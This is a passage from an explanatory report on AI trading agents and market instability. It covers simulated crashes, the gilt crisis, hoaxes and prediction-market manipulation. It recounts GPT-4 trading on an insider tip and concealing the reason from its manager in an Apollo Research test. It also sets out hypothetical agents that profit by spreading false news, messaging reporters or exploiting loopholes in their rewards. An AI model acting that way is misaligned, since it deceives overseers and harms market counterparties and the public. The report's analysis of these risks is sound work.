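The simulated markets are also unusually stable. Dou and colleagues draw each new asset's value from the same distribution, and the other investors follow the same rules for millions of periods. Real investors who lose $112 every time they chase a price may run out of money or stop. New investors may replace them, but an agent would have to learn how the newcomers behave before it could exploit them.

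Goldstein thinks the results carry over well to real markets. People may act differently in a laboratory than at work, but an algorithm doesn't change its behavior because it is in a laboratory. This answers an objection to experiments on people, but the simulated market may still not resemble a real one. The comparison between quiet and noisy markets showed that the agents' strategies depended on market conditions, so a small error in simulating those conditions could produce a different strategy.

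Learning agents may supply some of the behaviour that a planning agent would exploit. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models one Q-learning trader in a market with rational investors. The trader's demand depends on how profitable buying has been, and its purchases affect prices, so volatility changes over time and returns are partly predictable. A trader that buys more after good returns resembles a positive-feedback investor, so speculators could build bubbles at its expense even if every human had stopped chasing prices.

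## Language-model traders in simulated crashes

The learning agents described so far started out knowing nothing about markets and changed their behaviour when trades made money. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, has usually also been trained to follow instructions before anyone connects it to a market. To use one as a trader, its owner writes out a goal, software sends the model the latest prices and holdings, and the model replies with an order. Profits and losses don't change the model unless somebody uses them to train it again. Its policy therefore comes from the owner's instruction and from earlier training that mostly had nothing to do with trading.

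In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated share market for language-model traders. One trader's instruction was "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." It valued the share at $28 by dividing the expected dividend of $1.40 by the interest rate of 5%. The price was $29, so it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. Traders with other instructions kept following them even when this lost money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models aim to follow instructions accurately, not to maximise profit.

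This rules out one way an agent like Hall's Flo could arise. A language model that nobody retrains can't learn from its own profits that crashes can be profitable, although an agent that keeps notes on past trades might learn something similar. But if the owner tells it to make as much money as possible, a model that follows instructions well has much the same goal as an agent rewarded for profit. Thousands of owners may also rely on the same few models, so their agents could all respond to a fall in prices in the same way.

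### Three models in the same crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read short market descriptions that included recent prices and its holding of 300 shares, which it had either just bought or already lost 3% on. It answered nine times in each situation.

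When there was no news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in eight of nine answers when the price had just dropped 6% and its shares were already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when its shares were new, but sometimes sold when they were losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents into a simulated market for a single stock whose underlying value is always $100. Other traders buy when the price is below $100, and buy more the further it falls. When prices are volatile, each share sold moves the price up to five times as far, to reflect the loss of liquidity in May 2010. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is about how long a published language-model trading system took to make one. To reduce calls to the language models, the agents buy and sell with the frequencies measured in the first stage. When an agent sells, it sells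 all its shares in one order.

The crash begins when an outside seller unloads 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents, this lowers the price by 9.2%, and the price recovers within minutes. With agents, the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs, was:

| Number of agents | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

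The differences follow from the earlier answers. As the price falls, DeepSeek agents lose money and sell, which lowers the price further and leads other agents to do the same. In one run, their orders arrived just as the outside seller was finishing and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. Gemini agents also sell when they are losing money, but some buy the falling share, which offsets part of the selling. Luna agents do nothing, so the price moves as it would without them.

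The DeepSeek agents gain nothing from the deeper crash. When there are 400 of them, they sell about two-thirds of their shares at least 5% below value, and their owners end up 6.9% worse off than if the agents had held their shares. The agents amplify the crash unwittingly, more like Hall's crowd of Vals than like Flo.

The result for DeepSeek seems fairly solid within the simulation. When Wang and Saxena resampled the nine answers behind each frequency, 400 agents still deepened the crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. The Gemini results are less reliable. In a milder test, where the outside selling alone lowers the price by 2.6%, 800 Gemini agents deepened the fall to at least 5% in 92% of runs. With resampled answers, that figure ranged from 0% to 100%, because it depended on a few decisions to sell.

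How Luna trades in a crash depends on the role it is given. Wang and Saxena repeated the test with five investor roles, including a saver who holds shares for years and a momentum trader who follows recent price moves. The momentum traders sold as the price fell, and a mixed group of 400 Luna agents deepened the crash to 12.7%. An owner who asks for a momentum strategy can therefore make an otherwise harmless model destabilising.

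The simulations also tested false news. All three models usually sold in response, and with 300 or more agents the market crashed every time, though Luna mostly held its shares after a copy of the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. In some of these runs, Luna made each decision itself, and the market crashed as often as it had when decisions followed the measured frequencies.

Each of the 400 agents manages $30,000 of shares. Robinhood's agent accounts hold little more than $1,000 on average, so it would take roughly 12,000 of them to hold as much in total, and they would all have to own the same thinly traded share to cause a similar crash. In the false-news tests, the number of agents needed for a crash grew about in proportion to the depth of the market. Today's retail agents could perhaps disrupt a small company's shares in this way, but hardly those of a large one.

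### Limits that halt and limits that sell

Wang and Saxena next added hard limits outside the language model. No agent could hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that had lost 3% of the value of a full position could no longer trade. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the crash shrank from 17.3% to 9.2%, the same as with no agents. Freezing new orders from agents for ten minutes after a sudden fall had the same effect, and neither control has to wait for the model to respond.

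A limit's effect depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches it. A stop-loss, which sells the shares once the loss reaches 3%, turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into collapses that cut the price by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds, a weakness that portfolio insurance also had in 1987.

Halting an agent could in principle leave its owner unable to sell a falling share. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents sold so heavily that the price fell to between 9.6% and 11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares.

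The limit works so well in the crash because DeepSeek agents sell mainly after losing money, which is when the limit stops them. Agents that react to false news sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed with the limit alone. The limit would presumably do even less to stop an agent like Flo, which makes money as the price falls and would never reach a limit on losses.

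### Whether sharing a model is the problem

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations, removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what was left. More capable models traded more alike, while coming from the same company made no clear difference. The seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

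If the leftover part of each agent's order has variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the average across N agents has variance

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at about half the variance of a single model, so a million such agents would cancel out each other's errors only about as well as two independent traders.

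Trading agents that act alike can correct prices together or distort them together, depending on the quality of their information. In a simulated market, the price stayed closer to the share's value as language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same misleading commentary about the share's value, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

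This may help explain why DeepSeek agents did so much damage in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash. The agents received recent prices and their own losses, but no estimate of the share's value, so they had no direct way to tell that it was cheap at $91.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, finds that a natural remedy, having people use a wider variety of models, might not prevent a general sell-off. The October paper models AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents are rule-based, not language models, but Kohli bases the similarity of their opinions partly on Ross and colleagues' estimate. An agent's opinions decide which shares it favours, but separate automatic rules cut a client's total holdings when markets become volatile or when the client has lost more than 15%.

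When these agents controlled 5% of the market, they lowered share prices by about 1.4% or more in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Dividing clients equally among ten model providers made almost no difference. Giving clients different settings for the automatic rules reduced the effect by about half. Agents that favor the same share usually sell others to buy it, which mostly moves money between shares, whereas the automatic rules make many clients sell everything at the same time.

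Kohli also replayed historical share returns with agents managing 10% of the market. The largest fall of 2020 grew from 39.7% to about 48%. In 2008 the agents made the final low slightly less deep, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. These agents seem most dangerous in a fast crash, when they sell alongside everyone else and have no time to buy back.

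Mixing models did reduce the crash in Wang and Saxena's market. It reached 12.8% when they divided 400 agents among the three models, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. This is compatible with Kohli's finding because the language model decides whether to sell in Wang and Saxena's market, and another model may decide differently. In Kohli's market, an automatic rule decides, whichever model is used.

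Kohli's result would weaken if language models advised clients to leave the stock market instead of switching between shares. The paper includes a version of this, in which one provider's model suddenly becomes too pessimistic about all shares. Share prices fall by about 1.05% if that provider serves 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it serves 10%.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared Q-learning agents and language models as investors in a troubled fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to take their money out now or stay. An investor who leaves gets $1. One who stays later gets

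$$\frac{N - W(1+\lambda)}{N - W}\,R\theta$$

where N is the 50 investors, W is the number who leave, and θ is the fund's financial health. R is 2, so staying in a perfectly healthy fund that nobody leaves pays $2. To raise each dollar of cash, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, so λ is 0.25. If θ is 0.6, the payoff from staying depends on the others as follows:

| Other investors who leave | 0 | 20 | 29 |
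|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from staying | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.79 |

An investor should therefore stay if fewer than 20 others leave, and leave if more than 20 do. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, it is possible in theory for everyone to stay or for everyone to leave.

After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, each told to maximise its return. They also made the right choice when one option was always better, but at values of θ in between, some left and some stayed, even though they had the same model and instruction. In their written reasoning, some expected everyone to stay because that paid best, while others prepared for the worst.

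Anand and colleagues then made the fund's return random. Its investments paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language models calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents began to leave the fund even when staying was clearly better, at values of θ as high as about 0.85.

The way Q-learning updates its estimates explains this. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so staying is worth $1.60 on average. Each time the fund pays nothing, the agent lowers its estimate for staying by a tenth. Five failures in a row bring the estimate from $1.60 down to about $0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. Any five attempts have a 1 in 3,125 chance of all failing, but training is long enough for this to happen. The agent then leaves and, like Dou and colleagues' speculators in the noisy market, rarely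 corrects its mistake. If enough agents do this, staying becomes worse for the rest as well.

Those speculators earned more because of their shared mistake, but these investors earn less. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, calls this outcome "lose-lose", in contrast to collusion, which benefits the agents. Investors who leave harm those who stay, but the Q-learning agents don't profit from this, since each would have made more if they had all stayed.

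Anand and colleagues told the language models how the payoffs worked and what condition the fund was in, so their results don't establish that language models make steadier investors than Q-learning agents. They got similar results when they replaced the equations with a plain-language description, but that description still contained the figures needed for the calculation. In a real run, investors have to guess most of those figures. The wording also mattered, since fewer of the models left when the instructions described an abstract choice without mentioning a fund.

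Central banks are planning a broader comparison. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint effort by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Its aims include finding out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and its announcement contains no findings. The plans focus on correlated decisions and don't mention testing whether an agent would seek to profit from instability.

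### Profit from an insider tip

A 2023 experiment comes closer to that question. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) recounts that the model received an insider tip, traded on it, and later had to report the trade to a fictional manager. Its reports could hide the real reason for the trade, although the instructions didn't tell it to lie.

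Insider trading makes money at the expense of whoever takes the other side without knowing about the tip. Byrd's agent learned to spoof because spoofing had earned rewards, but GPT-4 had no record of past trading profits to learn from and traded on the tip given only a goal, some pressure and an opportunity.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that the test doesn't establish that GPT-4 had its own intention to deceive, because the model was acting out a role in a story. The distinction matters a great deal for understanding the model but less for the market, because somebody who sells shares to an insider trader loses the same amount whether the trader has intentions or is continuing a story.

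GPT-4's chance of making the trade also changed substantially depending on whether its instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged insider trading, even though the opportunity and the pressure stayed the same. An owner can therefore make such trades less likely by forbidding them, but only if the owner has thought of them in advance. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the test is better evidence that a language model can behave this way than of how often a current one would.

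The crash simulations were poorly suited to revealing this kind of behaviour. Wang and Saxena's agents start with shares that lose value when the price falls, and Kohli's can't sell short. The investors in Anand and colleagues' fund get at most $1 for leaving, however badly the others do. These experiments can show how shared reactions, or shared mistakes in learning, make a fall worse for the agents' owners as well as for everyone else.

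A researcher looking for a Flo among language models would have to give an agent put options, tell it to make as much money as possible, and place it in a market where heavy selling could force others to sell. A language model might work out that selling would be profitable without further training, because its training data probably includes accounts of forced sales and market crashes. It might also plan the trade in advance, as the planning agents did with their bubbles.

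## Profit from political shocks

An agent that can plan a trade in advance can profit from a price fall that its own orders didn't cause, such as one that follows an alarming government budget or the outbreak of war. A trader who can bring about such an event, or convince others that it has happened, can bet on the fall beforehand. Trading can also destabilize politics without any trader intending it, by raising the price of bread or the interest a government pays on its debt.

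No learning agent is known to have caused a political shock for profit. The evidence comes from people who tried something similar, from programs with fixed rules and from studies of whole markets.

### A portfolio that gains from war

Elon Musk gave an extreme example to a meeting of American state governors on 15 July 2017. According to GeekWire, he imagined an AI meant to maximise the value of a portfolio of defence shares. The AI might send a passenger jet over a war zone and then tell the combatants that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk was alluding to the Malaysia Airlines jet that came down over Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not think an AI had been behind it. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) also reports his broader claim that an AI might start a war with false news stories, forged press releases and emails that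 seem to come from somebody else.

The AI in this story already holds the shares, so it never has to trade. Everything it does to raise their value happens outside the market, and an exchange that checked its orders would find nothing wrong.

It also couldn't learn the plan by trial and error, because a Q-learning agent would have to start a war by accident before it could discover that wars are profitable. Musk's AI must therefore predict the consequences of something it has never tried. It also needs some way to act other than placing orders, which is all that many trading agents can do. People have used false reports to make money for centuries, and a language model with access to email or social media could publish one, so this part of Musk's story needs the least new technology.

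### False news

On 21 February 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover, called himself Colonel du Bourg, and announced that Napoleon was dead and the French monarchy restored. Britain had been at war with France for most of the previous twenty years, and peace would raise the value of British government debt. He asked for the news to be sent to the Admiralty in London by semaphore telegraph, then travelled to London himself, repeating it at inns along the way. Three men dressed as French officers celebrated in London.

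Government securities rose sharply that morning and fell when the government denied the story. The Stock Exchange found that a small group had sold more than £1.1 million of these securities that day, most of which it had bought the week before. A court convicted several people, including the member of Parliament Andrew Cochrane-Johnstone and his nephew Lord Cochrane, whose guilt historians still dispute.

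The hoax worked partly because rumours of Napoleon's defeat had been going round all month. People in London believed it for a few hours, and it had no effect on the war.

A similar American hoax did have political consequences. In May 1864, during the Civil War, the newspapermen Joseph Howard and Francis Mallison forged a proclamation in which President Lincoln called for 400,000 more soldiers. They hoped to profit from a rise in the price of gold. Two New York newspapers printed the forgery, and on Lincoln's orders, the army closed both for a few days.

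By 2013 some trading programs were reading the news. On 23 April hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured", KQED (2013) reported. The main American share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. Reuters put the fall in the value of the S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. The AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered just as fast.

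Accounts differ on whether people or programs sold first. In *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) blames a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", but says regulators had not identified the firm behind it. In *Tweet Retreat*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel (2013) that the first high-frequency firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet. Most such programs respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought people had sold first and programs had joined in once prices were falling.

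A person can read a tweet and sell within fifteen seconds, but a cautious program might also have waited that long to see whether the story spread. According to R&D World, Twitter users shared the tweet 4,000 times in under five minutes, and nobody knows for certain what caused the crash. Gandel thinks many firms' programs probably did read the tweet. Hunsader suggested that the bad news may have led them to sell faster than usual once real selling began. The language-model traders in Wang and Saxena's simulations usually sold in response to the false news itself.

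The hackers don't seem to have been after trading profits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes a group that attacked news organisations and governments in support of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and alleges no trading on the tweet. But prosecutors also accused one member of extorting money from businesses he had hacked.

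A trader who knew about the tweet in advance, sold $100 million of index futures just before it, and bought them back after a 1% fall would have earned about $1 million before costs. They would have had to buy the futures back within minutes, which is easier for a program than for a person.

Ten years later, a hoax moved prices without anyone breaking into a news agency's account. In May 2023, fake images of smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Deutsche Bank strategist Jim Reid described "a very brief selloff" and noted suggestions that AI had generated the original picture (Fortune, 2023). Of these cases, this is the closest to what an AI could do by itself, although nobody has shown that an AI decided to publish the picture or that whoever published it was trading.

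An agent would have trouble learning to spread false reports by trial and error in a real market, because repeated hoaxes make traders suspicious and lead investigators to look for whoever profited. It could practise in a simulated market, but the simulated traders might believe any report, and the spoofing experiments had the same weakness. A language model might not need the practice, since its training data probably includes accounts of some of these hoaxes.

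### The gilt crisis of 2022

Market stress can also affect politics without deception. On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, the British finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, announced £45 billion of tax cuts and signalled a surge in borrowing. The pound slumped and the government's borrowing costs soared, according to City A.M.'s *Mini budget market turmoil partly triggered BoE emergency intervention, dep governor says*. Investors were selling British government bonds, called *gilts*. A gilt's interest rate, or *yield*, rises when its price falls, and yields rose by more than a percentage point in four days.

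Some of the sellers were forced to sell. Many British pension schemes have promised their members fixed pensions for decades ahead. When interest rates fall, the cost of these promises rises, but so does the price of gilts, which is why schemes hold them as protection. *Liability-driven investment* funds, or LDI funds, borrow to give a scheme the protection of more gilts than it has paid for. They held £300 billion of assets at the start of September.

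*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension scheme that has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. It puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys the gilts, and keeps the other £70. If gilts lose a fifth of their value, the fund's gilts are worth £120, just enough to repay the debt. The scheme could easily rescue the fund with its £70, but its trustees may have to approve the payment first. The lenders want cash immediately, so the fund sells gilts.

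The real funds had borrowed less relative to their capital than in this example. At the start of the month, their assets were less than twice their capital, rather than five times. But falling prices raise that ratio even if a fund borrows nothing more. A fund with £100 of capital and £100 of debt starts at 2. If its £200 of gilts lose a fifth of their value, it has £160 of gilts and £60 of capital, a ratio of about 2.7. The real funds also reached 2.7 in the week of the budget.

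*An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023), a Bank of England working paper, describes how the rise in yields led lenders and derivatives counterparties to demand more cash and collateral, which forced funds to sell quickly. It quotes a senior London banker: "It was not quite a Lehman moment. But it got close." Jon Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that fund managers' warnings, taken at face value, implied at least £50 billion of further long-term gilt sales within a short time, in a market that traded about £12 billion on an average day.

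The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the purchases as a temporary and targeted backstop against "fire-sale dynamics", the same loop of forced sales that Danielsson and Shin traced in the 1998 crisis.

Pinter and colleagues estimated how much the funds had contributed by comparing gilts of similar maturity. The budget should have affected two such gilts about equally, so if the one that LDI funds held more of fell further, the funds' selling probably explains the difference. At the worst point the gap was about 7%. The three economists infer from this that the funds caused half of the total fall and the budget probably caused the rest. One of them works at the Bank, but the estimate is not the Bank's official view.

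The working paper behind the estimate, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), also attributes about half the fall to forced sales, but puts the discount at around 10%. That figure is easier to reconcile with "half", because a 20-year gilt loses about 20% of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. Both figures could be too low. If the funds' selling lowered the price of every gilt, including those they didn't own, a comparison between gilts would miss that effect. Without the Bank's purchases, prices might also have fallen further, with forced sales causing a larger share of the fall.

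The funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the budget, nearly a third of it in the first five days. They used most of the money to repay debt. The funds unwittingly amplified the fall in prices and lost money doing so, because they had to sell at prices that their own sales had lowered. Schemes that shared a fund had particular trouble rescuing it because they had to coordinate first. These pooled funds sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single owner.

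### How much this contributed to Truss's fall

Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and his successor dropped nearly all the tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. Selling by LDI funds caused half of the fall in gilt prices, but that does not make the funds half responsible for these political events. Gilts would still have fallen a long way without that selling, and the pound had slumped as well. Truss had also lost the support of many of her party's members of Parliament, and her home secretary resigned the day before she did.

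Forced selling probably made Truss's position worse. It turned a large rise in borrowing costs into an emergency that threatened pension funds, and the central bank had to intervene within five days of the budget. A tax cut that appears to have endangered people's pensions is harder for a government to defend than one that is only unpopular. But nobody has estimated what would have happened to her in a calmer market, and a decision by a few hundred politicians is much harder to model than the price of a bond.

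The crisis began with a political decision, not with the funds, but the funds' sales would have benefited anyone who had bet against gilts. Fund managers were warning the Bank about the sales to come, and a trader who heard the same warnings could have sold first, as some people did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. None of these studies shows that anyone did so in 2022. If an agent like Hall's Flo had, its reward would have depended on how far gilts fell, regardless of what happened to the government.

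### Speculation, food prices and riots

World food prices were at a peak in 2008, when there were more than 60 food riots in 30 countries, and again at the end of 2010, when the Arab Spring uprisings began. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) argue that people tolerate even a cruel government while it keeps them fed, but that almost any incident can set off a revolt once food becomes unaffordable. In their data, riots become likely when the United Nations' food price index rises above 210.

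Lagi and colleagues attribute the price peaks to speculators and the slower underlying rise to the American policy of turning maize into ethanol. If they are right, people who bought grain contracts only to make money helped set off deadly riots, even if they neither wanted nor expected them.

This argument requires both that speculation raises prices and that high prices cause riots. The evidence for the second claim depends heavily on how the riots are counted. Lagi and colleagues calculate a probability below one in ten million that so many riots would have occurred above the price threshold by chance. That test treats every riot as independent evidence, but riots spread from one country to another and every country faced the same world price. When Lagi and colleagues count the whole Arab Spring as a single event, the probability rises to just under 6%. They also chose the threshold after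 looking at the riots.

Their forecasts have a mixed record. On 13 December 2010 two of the researchers sent the US government a report warning that food prices could lead to unrest. Four days later Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street trader, set himself on fire, and the protests that followed began the Arab Spring. A follow-up, *UPDATE February 2012* (2012), forecast that a new bubble would lift food prices above their earlier peaks by the beginning of 2013 unless governments limited speculation and ethanol. Prices rose after a drought in the US in the summer of 2012, but the index was still below its 2011 peak at the start of 2013.

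Whether speculation raised prices is more disputed. Critics often blamed the boom on index funds, which buy contracts on many commodities at once. In a 2010 report for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders tested whether changes in the funds' positions helped to predict later price changes. They found no good evidence that the funds had caused a bubble. They also observed that prices had risen for some products, such as rice, in which index funds invested very little.

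Irwin and Sanders' findings are strong evidence against the claim that index-fund money pushed up food prices. They don't rule out every effect of speculation, because hedge funds that chase rising prices trade differently from index funds, and a test of short-term timing can miss an effect that builds up slowly. Still, Lagi and colleagues' argument requires speculation to explain most of each price peak, which seems doubtful. High food prices may well have contributed to the unrest even if speculators did little to raise them.

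### Bets on events

On a prediction market, people bet on events directly. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. At 10 cents each, $10,000 buys 100,000 contracts, which pay $100,000 if the event occurs. A buyer who made the event occur would profit as long as doing so cost less than $90,000.

Few bettors can start a war to win a bet, but many other events are easier to bring about. Masnick (2026), in *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth*, recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation into fake wins posted by influencers whom Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, had hired. One video showed a $100,000 win on a bet that President Trump would publicly say "McDonald's". Such a bet is very easy to corrupt because the speaker can settle it with a single word. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase,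 ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet he would say, apparently as a joke.

Two other cases concerned wars. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found an unauthorised edit to its map of the fighting in Ukraine. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad just as Polymarket was due to settle bets that depended on the map. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote that gamblers had threatened him over his report that an Iranian missile had hit Israel. They wanted him to say that the damage came from an intercepted missile, which would have changed who won the bets.

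The fighting did not change in either case. Changing a map or a news report is far easier than changing the outcome of a battle, and the bet pays the same. A false map or report harms everyone who relies on it, including people who have never heard of the bet.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) examines when a reward for forecasting pays people to change the outcome. In performative prediction, a forecast can influence events because others act on it, but in this paper the forecaster acts on events directly. The paper studies *proper scoring rules*, which pay a forecaster the most, on average, for reporting honestly. One such rule pays $1 minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

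Suppose a government uses this rule to pay someone for forecasting a terrorist attack. The second column of the table shows what an honest forecaster earns on average. The third adds a bonus of $1 if no attack happens:

| Chance of an attack | Ordinary rule | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Under the ordinary rule, a forecaster who thinks the chance of an attack is 50% can gain 25 cents by making it certain. Preventing it would pay the same but may be much harder. With the bonus, the forecaster's average payment never rises as an attack becomes more likely, so the rule no longer rewards causing one. Honest forecasts remain the best choice because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

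Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harmful actions must, in the worst case, pay out roughly n times as much as an ordinary one. The payout grows because any forecaster might be able to cause the attack, so each needs a separate reason not to. They reach a similar result when the organiser's preferences are uncertain, and when the forecasters can take only a limited set of actions.

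Nobody pays such a bonus to bettors on Polymarket, whose winnings come from other bettors, or to holders of put options on an airline's shares. The incentive exists in both markets, but many prediction-market contracts are small and settle within days, so a learning agent would get far more practice with them than with wars or stock-market crashes. If the agent could also send emails and happened to message a reporter before a win, training would make it more likely to send another message.

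## Changing the reward, the agent or the market

The developers of that betting agent could penalize it for every message to a reporter, but only if they had thought of that behavior. Taking away its email account would also stop it from writing to a minister or to a company it had bet against, even if nobody had foreseen those messages. Most remedies for profit-seeking agents involve a similar choice. A precise remedy leaves honest trading alone but requires detailed knowledge of the harm, while a blunt one requires less knowledge but interferes with honest trading more often.

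### Charging an agent for harm

A harm charge lowers an agent's reward by the amount its trading costs other people. In a simulated market, developers can measure this cost by repeating a run without the agent. Real markets can't be rerun, so governments have charged for things they can count. In 2012 France introduced a tax on high-frequency traders that cancel or change more than 80% of their orders. Such a tax makes spoofing more expensive, but honest dealers may have to pay it too. It would not apply to the round trips in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation, because they involved only completed trades.

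In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Viral Acharya and three other economists proposed taxing financial firms according to the losses they would probably have when the whole system is in trouble. The tax would depend partly on a firm's average loss on the market's worst 5% of days, which is easy to calculate from past share prices. A fund run by Hall's Val would pay a high tax because it loses money in a crash. Flo makes money on the market's worst days, so it would rank among the safest traders under the same formula.

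A penalty for the agent's own risk is simpler still, because the firm already has the figures. In Cartea and colleagues' model, aversion to inventory discouraged spoofing, since the false order might be filled. But a risk penalty can also encourage manipulation. Suppose an agent holds a contract that it can't sell, which pays $100 if a share ends the week below $90. The chance of this is 50%, so waiting earns $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. The agent could instead guarantee the payout by selling enough shares to force the price below $90, at a cost of $60, and earn $40. An agent rewarded for average profit would wait. But if the reward also falls by 30 cents for each dollar of standard deviation, waiting scores $35 and forcing the price down still scores $40, so the agent would force the price down.

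Developers can also penalise a particular abuse if they have a way to recognise it. Suppose spoofing earns an agent $100 a day, a trick that nobody has named earns $80, and honest trading earns $20. A heavy penalty for spoofing moves the agent to the $80 trick. To get honest trading, the developers would have to find and penalise every strategy that earns more than $20. Byrd's recogniser probably had this problem, since other traders still lost heavily to agents that it scored as honest. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warns in the June 2026 draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that reward loophole exploitation may appear only once an agent is in live use.

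Even a firm that could calculate the right charge would have little reason to adopt it alone. The charge in the earlier worked example more than halved the agent's profit, while other people got the benefit. Investors comparing a fund that applied the charge with one that didn't would notice only the lower profit. A hedge fund wouldn't accept the charge, but a pension manager that owns shares in the whole market might, because it would also lose money in a crash.

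If regulators required firms to build public aims into agents' objectives, as Breeden has suggested, they would also have to inspect how firms train their agents. A firm could include a penalty for working against those aims but multiply it by 0.01, and a supervisor who checked only that the penalty existed would miss this.

### Limits on positions and orders

Supervisors can limit an agent's size without predicting what it will do. In the simplified benchmark example, manipulation was profitable only if the trader held more contracts than the number of trades used to calculate the average. A supervisor could remove that profit by capping the trader's contracts at that number, without knowing why the trader was buying.

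India has tried something like this since the Jane Street order. In September 2025 SEBI capped each trader's net position in options on any one index at ₹5,000 crore during the trading day. Exchanges check positions at least four random times a day, including once in the last 45 minutes, when pushing the index would have the most effect on expiring options. The cap works only if the exchange can add up everything a trader holds. A firm could keep its shares in one country and its options in another, and neither exchange would know the whole position.

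Limits on single orders guard against a different danger, orders entered by mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly set up a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped part of it, but $1.4 billion of sales went through before the trader cancelled the rest, and share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed. The trader could click past many of the warnings. According to the law firm Linklaters, European guidance issued after an inquiry into this crash covers both hard blocks, which nobody can click past, and soft ones.

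Flo would pass any such check, because its short sale in the earlier example was an ordinary order for a large fund. Loss limits wouldn't stop Flo either. They suit agents like Val, as long as the limits halt the agent instead of making it sell, as Wang and Saxena's simulations showed.

### Human approval and kill switches

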